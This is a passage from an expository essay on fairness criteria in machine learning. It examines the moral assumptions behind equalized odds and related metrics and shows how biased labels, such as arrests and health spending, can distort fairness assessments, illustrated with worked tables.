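If s and t differ from each other but are the same in every group, the groups' averages match exactly when their true positive rates match. The same holds for people with a negative label and the false positive rate, though a "yes" may have a different value for them. So even if a loan helps people who repay and harms people who default, equalized odds still equalizes the average benefit across groups among people with the same label.

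Requiring s and t to be the same in every group is a strong condition. Suppose that a reliable borrower who is turned down loses one unit of welfare in group A but two in group B, where people have fewer savings, and that approval harms nobody. If the lender refuses 20% of reliable borrowers in each group, their average loss is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. To bring group B's average loss down to group A's, the lender would have to refuse only 10% of reliable borrowers in group B, which equalized odds doesn't allow.

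This more general version still assumes that people with the same label have equal claims. If they don't, equalized odds compares the wrong people, and a classifier can satisfy it without giving equal prospects to people with equal claims.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* also points out that a bank adopting equal opportunity for men and women would assume that a loan is worth the same to every borrower, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that equal approval rates are right even if they leave both sexes worse off. Each assumption is open to dispute. For instance, a loan may help someone who can't repay it, and it isn't obvious that the bank may ignore what happens to defaulters.

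### What the other criteria assume

Heidari and colleagues carry out the same exercise for three other criteria. Predictive parity here covers both positive and negative predictions.

| Criterion | Benefit a person deserves | Benefit a person receives | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The label, Y | The prediction, Ŷ | Rawls |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction, Ŷ | Rawls |
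| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | Rawls |
| Predictive parity | The prediction, Ŷ | The label, Y | Roemer |

Equal accuracy is a poor criterion because it treats every error as the same kind of benefit, so an employee whose predicted salary is too high counts the same as one whose predicted salary is too low.

Demographic parity makes sense when everyone has an equal claim to what is being offered, but small changes in the assumptions can lead to a different criterion. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an invasive medical examination. They suppose that all patients deserve the same, that an examination is worth 1 to someone who has the disease and −1 to someone who doesn't, and that these values are reversed for going without one. A patient's benefit then depends on whether the decision was correct, so the principle requires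 equal accuracy across groups, not equal examination rates.

Predictive parity reverses the roles of label and prediction. Heidari and colleagues use drunk driving to show how a person could deserve something because of a prediction. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they cause an accident, because that is largely a matter of luck. Heidari and colleagues also describe an online course with a difficult oral exam, where students who fail have to wait a year to try again. A model uses data on how each student has studied to predict whether that student will pass. The benefit comes from passing rather than from the prediction, and students are plausibly responsible for chances that depend on how they studied. Among students predicted to pass, the same share of each race should therefore pass.

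Heidari and colleagues use Roemer's principle here because, in their version of Rawls's, what people deserve can't depend on the classifier. But their proof uses less of Roemer's principle than the name suggests, because it gives everyone with a positive prediction the same rank, whatever their group. In the trainee scheme, the classifier selects the top 56% of group A and the top 38% of group B, so the median member of group A is selected and the median member of group B is not. Roemer's ranking would count those two people as equally deserving, whereas predictive parity doesn't require comparing them.

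*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) compares several published attempts to match fairness criteria with theories of justice. The attempts all classify criteria based on error rates as expressions of equality of opportunity. They differ on demographic parity, which some classify as a form of equality of opportunity and others as egalitarianism.

### The incompatibility results as a moral disagreement

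Heidari and colleagues read the theorems about unequal base rates as reflecting a conflict between moral assumptions. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same label are equally deserving, while predictive parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. In most settings, at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so there is usually no moral reason to demand both criteria.

This is helpful if the only reason to care about either criterion is that it secures equal opportunity. But a judge may want a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant just to use it properly, without believing that anyone deserves jail because of a rating. That judge still faces the conflict between the criteria. Both assumptions may also be false. They are hard to accept for COMPAS, where equalized odds would require that a later arrest determines who deserves detention, and predictive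 parity would require that the risk rating does.

Arif Khan and colleagues see a different clash of values, between rewarding the qualifications people already have and giving people chances to develop new ones. An institution can do some of each. For example, a law firm might require applicants for paralegal jobs to have a certificate, choose by lottery which of the certified applicants to interview, and train the people it hires. On this account, the decision-maker has to choose a balance, whereas on Heidari and colleagues' account it has to find out which assumption is true.

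Arif Khan and colleagues classify demographic parity and equalized odds as attempts to apply Rawls, and write that both assume talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups. That assumption would support demographic parity, but equalized odds doesn't need the assumption, since it lets selection rates differ between groups when their labels differ.

### Fair equality of chances

Two of the researchers behind that proof, Loi and Heidari, later developed a more general principle with the philosopher Anders Herlitz in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023). The paper starts from what Rawls called imperfect procedures, which are meant to produce a just outcome but sometimes don't. A criminal trial is an example, because it should convict all and only the guilty but sometimes fails to. Elections don't count as imperfect procedures, because there is no right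 winner apart from the one the voters choose.

Their principle uses three variables:

- J, the justifier, is whatever morally justifies giving one person more than another in the decision at hand. It might be need, merit or responsibility.
- G, the group, is a socially salient trait, such as race or sex, that isn't part of the justifier.
- U, the utility, is the benefit or harm a person gets from the procedure. It can be a resource or an opportunity as well as happiness.

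Fair equality of chances requires that

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j), for any two groups g and g′ and every value j

where E stands for the average. People with equal claims should be able to expect the same benefit, whichever group they belong to.

Loi and colleagues use "luck" to mean everything else that affects U. For example, a court might acquit innocent people born on even dates more often than those born on odd dates, because the date happens to correlate with something in the evidence. They consider this unjust to the innocent people it convicts, but not unfair in their sense, since birth dates aren't socially salient. They would call it unfair if the court convicted 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race wasn't the cause.

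Loi and colleagues answer Hedden's coins and Long's grader by focusing on salient groups, which the rooms and course sections in those examples are not. The examples are therefore compatible with fair equality of chances, but that doesn't show that the principle is true. To support the principle, they rely on intuitions about cases like the convictions and on how well it fits other judgements. Long could accept that the convictions are troubling and explain this by the extra damage that concentrated mistakes do to a community.

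### Recovering the statistical criteria

Equalized odds follows if the label is the justifier and the decision is the benefit. Let D be the decision, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and assume that it follows automatically from the prediction. Now set J = Y and U = D. The average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the share of people for whom it is 1, so

E(D | g, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | g, Y = 1), the group's true positive rate

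E(D | g, Y = 0) = P(D = 1 | g, Y = 0), the group's false positive rate

Fair equality of chances requires both to be the same in every group. Setting J = D and U = Y instead gives sufficiency, because E(Y | g, D = 1) is the share of people in group g with a positive label among those who receive a "yes", and E(Y | g, D = 0) is the same share among those who receive a "no".

Loi and colleagues describe both cases as highly special. They concede that real-world labels may never meet the conditions for equalized odds, either because the records are biased or because nothing in the data corresponds to the moral ground for the decision. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* similarly distinguishes the observed ground truth, such as an arrest, from the moral ground truth, such as guilt.

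### Cash for pupils, and other cases

Loi and colleagues illustrate equalized odds with a city that gives out cash to keep children in school. They assume that the money is worth the same to every child, so U = D, and that a child has a claim to it only if the child would otherwise leave early. If the label accurately records who would leave, J = Y. The chance of getting the money should then be equal across races among children who would leave, and also among children who would stay.

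Suppose that there are 1,000 children of each race, and that black children are twice as likely to leave:

| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave early | 200 | 400 |
| Of those who would leave, get cash | 150 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Of those who would stay, get cash | 200 of 800 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Of those who get cash, would leave | 150 of 350 (43%) | 300 of 450 (67%) |
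| Of those who get nothing, would leave | 50 of 650 (8%) | 100 of 550 (18%) |

The last two rows may look unfair to black children, because the white children who get cash need it less on average and the black children who get nothing are more likely to drop out. Loi and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but any classifier here will violate one criterion or the other, and they think their principle gives a reason to accept this violation. That reason is good if leaving school is the only basis for a claim and the label records what each child would do without the money. Once the scheme is running, however, the records for children who receive cash show only what they did after receiving it.

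Loi and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars. After each client has driven alone for ten hours, the company estimates their risk of a fatal crash and recommends either racing or staying out. The benefit is survival, which is also the label, so U = Y. Loi and colleagues assume that people whom the company advised to race have a claim to survive, while people who ignored a warning don't have a comparable claim. The recommendation is therefore the justifier, J = D, and men and women whom the company advised to race should be equally likely to survive.

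Loi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this moral theory to fit the criterion, and that it leaves out the pleasure of racing and any injury short of death. The procedure also creates the claims by which we judge it, which is odd. A company that warned everybody, however safe they were, would leave nobody with a full claim to survive. The example works only to the extent that a warning has moral weight of its own, and a careless warning presumably has less.

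Insurance is a more realistic case. In joint work with Loi, included in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) argues that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. A premium can plausibly act as a justifier, since paying more entitles a customer to more cover. Equalized odds would instead require customers with equal claims to pay equal premiums on average. That makes little sense over a single year, because most drivers make no claim and a year without an accident doesn't show that a driver posed no risk.

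Baumann and Loi tested this criterion on 678,013 French motor policies, using the car's age as a stand-in for a protected attribute. A pricing model that ignored the car's age set premiums too high, relative to claims, for owners of cars less than ten years old. Adding the car's age to the model removed this systematic difference and slightly improved the predictions. Baumann and Loi warn that the result may not carry over to other data.

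### Equality or the worst-off group

All these derivations rest on the premise that fairness means equality, so the levelling-down objection to equality also applies to them. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* lists alternatives from political philosophy. A decision-maker could maximize the average benefit of the worst-off group, give that group's benefit extra weight, or make sure every group reaches some minimum.

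Heidari and colleagues used data from 1,994 American communities to train a model that predicts each community's rate of violent crime from 101 features, including family income and the number of police officers. They supposed that a prediction might affect policing, property values and investment. The protected group consisted of communities where most residents were not white. One version of the model maximized the average benefit of the worse-off group, subject to a limit on prediction error. They compared it with a method that controls gaps between the groups in overprediction and underprediction. These gaps are the nearest equivalents of unequal error rates when predictions are numbers.

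The comparison method quickly brought those gaps to zero but left the worse-off group with much less advantage than the other model did. Heidari and colleagues conclude that using a fairness measure whose moral assumptions don't hold can have devastating consequences for a disadvantaged group.

The experiment can't show how large such consequences are in practice, because the formulas for advantage were, in their words, "made up for illustration purposes only". With predictions (ŷ) and outcomes (y) scaled from 0 to 1, and higher numbers meaning less crime, the formulas were:

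| Community | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Mostly white | 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ |
| Mostly not white | 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y |

If a community's y is 0.5, raising its prediction by 0.1 lowers its advantage by 0.025 when most residents are white and raises it by 0.35 when most are not. The formulas thus make favourable predictions slightly harmful to mostly white communities and valuable to the others. Heidari and colleagues also scored the methods on the quantity that one method was designed to maximize, so that method's success is not surprising. The experiment still shows that closing gaps in prediction errors and helping the worse-off group can be different goals.

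### Agreeing on what people deserve

To apply any of this, an institution needs an account of what people deserve, and the proofs don't supply one. Heidari and colleagues leave the question to stakeholders and experts, and mention Roemer's proposal that each society decide it democratically. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, considers the view that benefits should follow desert. People who hold this view would compare groups only after holding fixed the traits they consider legitimate. For parole, these might include earlier convictions but not the education of a prisoner's parents, even if that predicted reoffending very well. Equal opportunity is the special case where the only legitimate trait is a positive label. Leben thinks the main challenge for this view is deciding which traits are legitimate.

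Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstance. They imagine a talented child in a circus family who practises hard. The family notices and offers more training, and the child practises harder. The child's success as an acrobat is due both to being born into that family and to effort, and there is no way to determine how much is due to each.

They also point out that an employer needs workers who are qualified now, not workers who would have been qualified in better circumstances. This is a practical reason to use present ability as the label. An employer may have good business reasons to hire the most able applicant even if that applicant's advantage came from an unfair start.

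The same problem affects the claim that equalized odds is Rawlsian. Arif Khan and colleagues explain that Rawls was concerned with people's chances to develop their talents from childhood onwards, and that an algorithm makes its decision too late to provide those chances. In Williams's warrior society, a classifier might recognize skilled fighters equally well among warriors' children and everyone else. It would satisfy equalized odds with skill as the label, and it would satisfy the formula if skill also counted as desert. The society would still violate Rawls's principle, because most children never had a chance to become skilled.

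### Fair to groups, unjust to individuals

Loi and colleagues present fair equality of chances as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure. A lottery satisfies it whatever the justifier is, because everyone has the same expected benefit. If the city gave cash to a random 30% of children, it would meet this condition but leave 70% of those who would drop out with nothing. A fair procedure may also have to meet requirements unrelated to its results, such as giving the people it affects an equal say.

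Treating groups fairly can also mean that fewer individuals get what they deserve. Suppose that the trainee ratings are correct and determine who deserves a place. The weaker version of the classifier makes 460 mistakes among the 2,000 trainees. Equalizing its error rates satisfies fair equality of chances but raises the number of mistakes to 580, because 120 more good trainees in group A lose their places.

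*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* gives an example from criminal trials in which a court convicts 75% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones, whether they are men or women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 2,000 | 500 |
| Innocent defendants | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Guilty and convicted | 1,500 | 375 |
| Innocent and convicted | 400 | 350 |
| Share of those convicted who are guilty | 79% | 52% |

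An innocent woman runs the same risk of conviction as an innocent man, so the court satisfies fair equality of chances. Yet almost half the women it convicts are innocent, compared with about a fifth of the men. The court could lower the share for women by requiring stronger evidence against them, but innocent men would then run a higher risk of conviction than innocent women.

The main theorem of *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* is that an imperfect procedure without a random element is bound to be unfair to some group. The theorem depends on counting every trait other than the justifier as morally arbitrary. Loi and colleagues avoid this result by considering only socially salient groups. But a theory of what people deserve doesn't explain why salience should matter, since under that theory a defendant's sex is no more arbitrary than their date of birth. The paper concludes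 that the choice of groups needs a separate philosophical defence.

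## How recorded labels differ from the grounds that justify unequal treatment

As a standard of fairness, equalized odds depends on the label matching the justifier, the moral ground for treating people differently. A label can fail to match in at least four ways. It may copy an earlier discriminatory decision. It may measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing less well in one group than in another. It may be accurate but depend on luck. Or it may accurately record something that injustice caused. A better label can fix some of these problems, but not all.

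### Labels that copy an earlier decision

Some labels record an institution's decision about a person rather than the person's own conduct. An employer that wants to automate hiring can't know how well every past applicant would have worked, but it knows whom its managers hired. If it uses "hired" as the label, the classifier learns to predict the managers' decisions. If the managers turned away able women, a classifier that copied all their decisions would turn away the same women and still satisfy equalized odds.

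People who use the criterion can easily confuse recorded labels with the grounds that justify unequal treatment. Hardt and colleagues introduce equal opportunity with three examples of a positive label: not defaulting on a loan, being admitted to a college and receiving a promotion. The first label records what borrowers did, but the other two record what colleges and employers decided. A classifier that gives men and women equal chances among the people a college admitted in the past may still give them unequal chances among the people who deserved admission.

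Records of hiring decisions and supervisors' ratings are likely to contain bias. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) notes that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that race and gender biases affect both. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) cites a finding that one in five people from sexual or gender minorities report discrimination in hiring, promotions and pay. Neither paper measures how much bias a particular hiring classifier inherited from its labels.

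Kusner and Loftus also discuss guilty verdicts, which are decisions too. A jury's racism can affect a verdict directly, and racism elsewhere in society can affect it by leaving a defendant with a worse lawyer. Researchers usually can't observe a jury's racism, but they can assume different amounts of it and see how much their conclusions change. An employer could do the same with its managers' decisions. This would show which conclusions depend on the managers having been fair, but it wouldn't show whether the managers were fair.

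### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica tested COMPAS against new arrests, which differ from new offences whenever someone gets away with a crime or the police arrest the wrong person. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that these errors, among other problems, make such datasets a poor fit for comparing fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes their objections to the COMPAS data, including that an arrest is not a valid measure of what researchers want to know, and that nobody can correct for the error because there is no reliable record of who offended. It accepts these objections but uses the data anyway, with a warning, so that readers can compare its results with earlier ones.

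Critics of arrest data often assume that it exaggerates crime by black people. For drug and traffic offences there is plenty of evidence that it does, because police go looking for these offences and minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. Some researchers have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined whether those arrests are a reliable substitute for offences. They used reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, covering about 3.5 million violent incidents. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest:

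| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

For violent crime, arrests missed black offenders more often than white ones. Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for black ones. Police made an arrest in 26% of these cases in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates were similar for both races. But Memphis had 51% of the state's cases with a black offender and 5% of those with a white one.

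Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are black, and people in areas with a history of heavy policing may be less willing to help the police. The data include too little about cooperation to test the second explanation properly. The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime. The remaining difference was close to zero for assaults. But its size and even its direction changed depending on which cases they included, such as those with a black victim, so they draw no causal conclusion.

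These findings make ProPublica's error rates harder to interpret. Someone whom COMPAS rates as higher risk and who commits a crime without being caught counts as a false positive. For violent crime, this may happen more often with black defendants, which would make their false positive rate look too high compared with the white rate. For drug offences, the distortion probably goes the other way. ProPublica counted new arrests for both kinds of crime. Florida was not among the 16 states, and a difference that arises mainly between police forces may not exist within a single county. So the study doesn't show whether ProPublica would have found a larger or smaller racial gap if it had known who reoffended.

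The FBI data omit crimes that nobody reported, and some agencies may leave out cases that didn't lead to an arrest. Still, the differences between offences are large enough to matter. Only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests could badly underestimate the risk that sex offenders of any race pose.

### Health spending as a measure of need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and training label of one widely used product, along with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software didn't use race. Its training label was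 the total cost of a patient's care in the following year.

The software looked fair when judged by that label, but black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Later costs at a given score were about the same for both groups, averaging $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile of scores, and at that threshold black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed the difference in health.

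Hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or discrimination between doctors and patients. A tool that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

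To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. As Obermeyer and colleagues report, this raised the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and looked at the top 3% of patients by each model's score:

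| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients, although each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other two measures. Ordinary accuracy checks would have shown little difference between the models. The study tested calibration, but an equalized odds test would have had the same weakness. With cost as the label, it would have compared black and white patients whose care cost the same, not those who needed the same care.

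The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a trial, the maker and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers described putting the new label into the product as a goal.

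Other researchers have since used the case as a standard example. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) cites it as a reason for developers to ask whether their target is an appropriate substitute for patients' outcomes or needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same programmes to examine which risk factors a model should use when its label is biased.

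Counting chronic conditions is clearly better than counting dollars, but it may not remove all the bias. A condition is usually recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, and poor care leads to missed diagnoses (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*). Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. If it can do little for some very ill patients, a hospital has to decide whether need or likely benefit gives someone the stronger claim to a place.

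### Outcomes that depend on luck

A perfectly measured outcome can still be the wrong basis for a decision because it depends on luck. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, two people drive home equally drunk on the same road, and only one comes across a pedestrian.

Suppose the police catch and fine every drunk driver and nobody else. Groups A and B each have 10,000 drivers, and twice as many people drive drunk in group A as in group B. In both groups, a drunk driver has a 2% chance of crashing and a sober driver has a 0.2% chance.

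| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers, all fined | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sober drivers, none fined | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Drunk drivers who crash | 20 | 10 |
| Sober drivers who crash | 18 | 19 |
| Of those who crash, fined | 20 of 38 (53%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Of those who don't crash, fined | 980 of 9,962 (9.8%) | 490 of 9,971 (4.9%) |

The police treat everyone according to what they did, yet their policy violates equalized odds if the label is a crash. Neither group is luckier than the other. The error rates differ because a crash is a poor sign of who was drunk, and more people in group A were drunk. If the label is drunk driving, the police make no errors and satisfy the criterion. They could also satisfy it with a crash as the label by fining everyone who crashes and nobody else, but 98% of drunk drivers would then escape a fine and some sober drivers would be fined for bad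 luck.

Luck can affect legal punishment, though. Many legal systems punish a drunk driver who kills someone much more severely than one who gets home safely, and some people think this is right. The argument against counting luck is more convincing when the decision comes before the outcome. If a reliable borrower falls ill a year after getting a loan and misses payments, the lender records a default, but it's hard to see why the illness would have weakened their claim to the loan when they applied.

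### Accurate labels that injustice produced

In a lending example from Kusner and Loftus, some employers discriminate against people with disabilities, who then earn less and find it harder to repay a loan. The lender's records of who repaid may still be entirely correct. Suppose that of 100 disabled applicants, 50 would repay, and another 30 would have repaid if employers had treated them fairly. Equal opportunity protects only the 50. Under full equalized odds, the lender may refuse the other 30 as often as it refuses defaulters without disabilities.

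The lender may not be wronging those 30 people. It didn't discriminate against them in the job market, it needs its money back, and a loan they can't repay could leave them worse off. Their complaint is arguably against the employers, or against a government that failed to stop the discrimination. But the refusal does add to the harm they have already suffered. Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks that compounding an earlier wrong counts against a decision.

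### A test for evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) argue that Hellman's account covers too much. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. By some estimates, violent crime is five times as common in black neighbourhoods as in white ones, so both systems would send more police to black neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents to more mistaken stops. Both would compound past injustice, yet the system based on past records seems less fair.

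Loi and colleagues imagine the police raising the standard of evidence for acting on crime records until both systems have the same false positive rate. They think the system based on crime records would still seem less fair, so a difference in error rates doesn't explain why it seems that way.

Their explanation is about why each kind of evidence is informative. A camera would capture a crime in any society. Past crime predicts future crime in a particular neighbourhood partly because of segregation, lack of investment, and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in minority areas. These policies concentrated poverty in certain places, and crime followed. Loi and colleagues therefore propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. The test has four steps:

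1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, meaning social processes that systematically disadvantage a large group.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be a guide to the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

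Loi and colleagues apply the test to policing, lending and medicine:

| Evidence | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated, neglected area | More crime there | Fails |
| Past crime around a busy station | More crime there | Passes |
| Several recent break-ins on one block | Another break-in | Passes |
| An applicant's ZIP code | Repayment of a loan | Fails |
| Type 2 diabetes that makes a drug less effective | Less benefit from the drug | Passes |
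| Unstable housing | Less benefit from treatment | Fails |

Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using evidence that fails this test to punish or restrict people, but they think the failure can be a reason to use it to help them. If unstable housing makes it hard for patients to store medicine or attend appointments, a hospital shouldn't deny them treatment, but it could use the same prediction to offer them transport or help with housing. A city could respond to crime records with better street lighting instead of more patrols. Equalized odds doesn't distinguish between these uses, because the error rates are the same however the predictions are used.

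Loi and colleagues argue that acting on a prediction can seem perfectly acceptable, as when police send extra officers to a crowded station. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the cameras seem fairer only because they respond to crimes that have already happened. The station example probably supports their test better than the cameras do, because it lets us compare one prediction with another.

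The test is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Evidence can lose only part of its value, so a pass or fail requires a cutoff. The test also requires a judgement about a hypothetical society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, which seems fair for ZIP codes. They are less persuasive when they suggest that the link between past convictions and future crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination, because some people would presumably still offend repeatedly for other reasons.

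A bigger limitation is that the test applies to the evidence for an outcome, not to the outcome itself. A disabled applicant may have no income because employers discriminated. People without an income would miss payments in a just society too, so evidence of low income passes, and the test allows the lender to refuse the loan. Similarly, in the diabetes case, injustice may have contributed to a patient's illness, but the drug does work less well for that patient, and Loi and colleagues accept that a hospital may take this into account. The test would stop a lender from judging people by their ZIP codes, but it doesn't help those whose missed payments result from exclusion.

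### Whether a better target is the answer

A defender of equalized odds can reply that the problem in all these cases is the choice of label, not the criterion. If the label records what justifies unequal treatment, equalized odds compares the right people. Hardt and colleagues tell users to "choose reliable target variables". They warn that measurements of the target may be unreliable or biased, and say that collecting a good one requires close knowledge of the field. They also don't treat their criterion as proof of fairness, so an agency that declared a risk tool fair because its error rates, measured against arrests, matched across groups would be ignoring the paper that introduced the criterion.

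The health case is good evidence for this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biased labels can be fixed by changing the label rather than by finding a new statistical technique. Ceccon and colleagues added different flaws to training data and found that biased labels did more damage than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group.

The health software was a success by the usual measures because it predicted costs well, and its makers had little reason to suspect that cost was the wrong target. Hardt and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the broad success of supervised learning, which is machine learning that uses labels, shows that observed outcomes are available in many important applications.

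Changing the label a classifier predicts works best when the problem is how the outcome is measured and a better measure exists. Hospitals, for example, record illness as well as spending. Courts have no comparable record of crime, and Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the FBI data alone can't correct the bias in arrests. An employer whose label copies its managers' decisions can switch to a measure of performance, but that measure may depend on biased ratings, and the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected.

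When a recorded outcome depends partly on luck, the risk the person posed is a better target. A breath test comes close to measuring that risk for drunk drivers. For loans and bail, another model usually has to estimate it, so an auditor would be checking one prediction against another.

When an accurate label results from injustice, measuring more carefully doesn't correct for it. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate whether someone would have repaid if employers had not discriminated, though they acknowledge that data alone generally can't show which causal model is right. A lender that followed even a correct model would approve some people who will default. The lender would lose money, and the borrowers might end up in debt they can't manage. A government could guarantee the loans or help the applicants find work, which would shift the cost from the lender to the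 public.

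## What equalized odds measures when labels are biased or missing

Institutions often can't switch to a better label, so they need to know how far a biased one can mislead them. In both groups, the trainee classifier selects 80% of the trainees whom supervisors rated successful and 20% of the others. If supervisors marked down good trainees in group B, the trainees who merited a place may have very different chances of selection in the two groups, despite these equal error rates. The size of the difference depends on which of the marked-down trainees the classifier selects.

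### Good trainees with bad ratings

Suppose the ratings in group A are all correct. In group B, 450 trainees deserved a successful rating, but supervisors gave one to only 300 and marked the other 150 unsuccessful. The 700 trainees in group B without a successful rating then include 150 who deserved one and 550 who didn't.

Suppose also that the classifier treats the 150 like everyone else with a bad rating and selects 20% of them. This could happen if supervisors marked down people from one neighbourhood and the classifier learned to reject the same people using the addresses on their application forms. It then selects 240 of the 300 deserving trainees in group B with good ratings and 30 of the 150 with bad ones, or 270 of 450. A deserving trainee in group B therefore has a 60% chance of a place, compared with 80% in group A, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds on the ratings.

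Let f be the share of a group's deserving members whom supervisors marked down, which is 1/3 in group B. If merit affects the predictions only through the rating, the share of deserving people whom the classifier selects is

(1 − f) × TPR + f × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the rates measured against the ratings. For group B, this is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The shortfall compared with group A is f × (TPR − FPR), so it grows as the classifier gets better at predicting the ratings. A classifier that reproduced every rating would select all the deserving trainees in group A and only two thirds of those in group B. With labels like these, the better predictions that Hardt and colleagues wanted to encourage would make the treatment of group B less fair.

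*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) considers the opposite assumption, that predictions depend on the true label and not on the recorded one. This would be the case if supervisors had marked down deserving trainees at random, so that nothing on the forms distinguished them from other deserving trainees. The false negative rate measured against the ratings is then correct, provided that supervisors never gave anyone an undeserved good rating. The classifier would select 80% of the 450 deserving trainees in group B, including 120 of the 150 with bad ratings. Since it selects 140 people with bad ratings in total, only 20 of the 550 undeserving trainees would get a place. Deserving trainees would have the same chance in both groups, but undeserving trainees would be much more likely to get a place in group A.

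The company's error tables are the same in both cases, and also in the two extreme cases where the classifier selects as few or as many of the 150 as the tables allow:

| Marked-down trainees selected in group B | Deserving trainees selected | Undeserving trainees selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 150 | 240 of 450 (53%) | 140 of 550 (25%) |
| 30 of 150 | 270 of 450 (60%) | 110 of 550 (20%) |
| 120 of 150 | 360 of 450 (80%) | 20 of 550 (4%) |
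| 140 of 150 | 380 of 450 (84%) | 0 of 550 (0%) |
| Group A, for comparison | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) derive general limits of this kind for any given number of wrongly negative labels. They also show that the true rate of missed positives is lower than the measured rate only if the classifier selects a larger share of the people wrongly labeled negative than of those correctly labeled positive, which they think unlikely. In the trainee example, the classifier would have to select more than 120 of the 150.

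Fogliato and colleagues applied their limits to COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest. They assumed that arrest records were accurate for black defendants but missed enough white reoffenders to make the two races' true reoffending rates equal. With ProPublica's original counts, the false positive rate for white defendants would then be between 5% and 29%, and the false negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with 45% and 28% for black defendants. So neither gap between the races would disappear, and in most of the cases they considered, the gaps would be wider than the ones ProPublica reported. The assumption fits drug offences better than violent crime, for which later FBI data showed that arrests missed black offenders more often than white ones.

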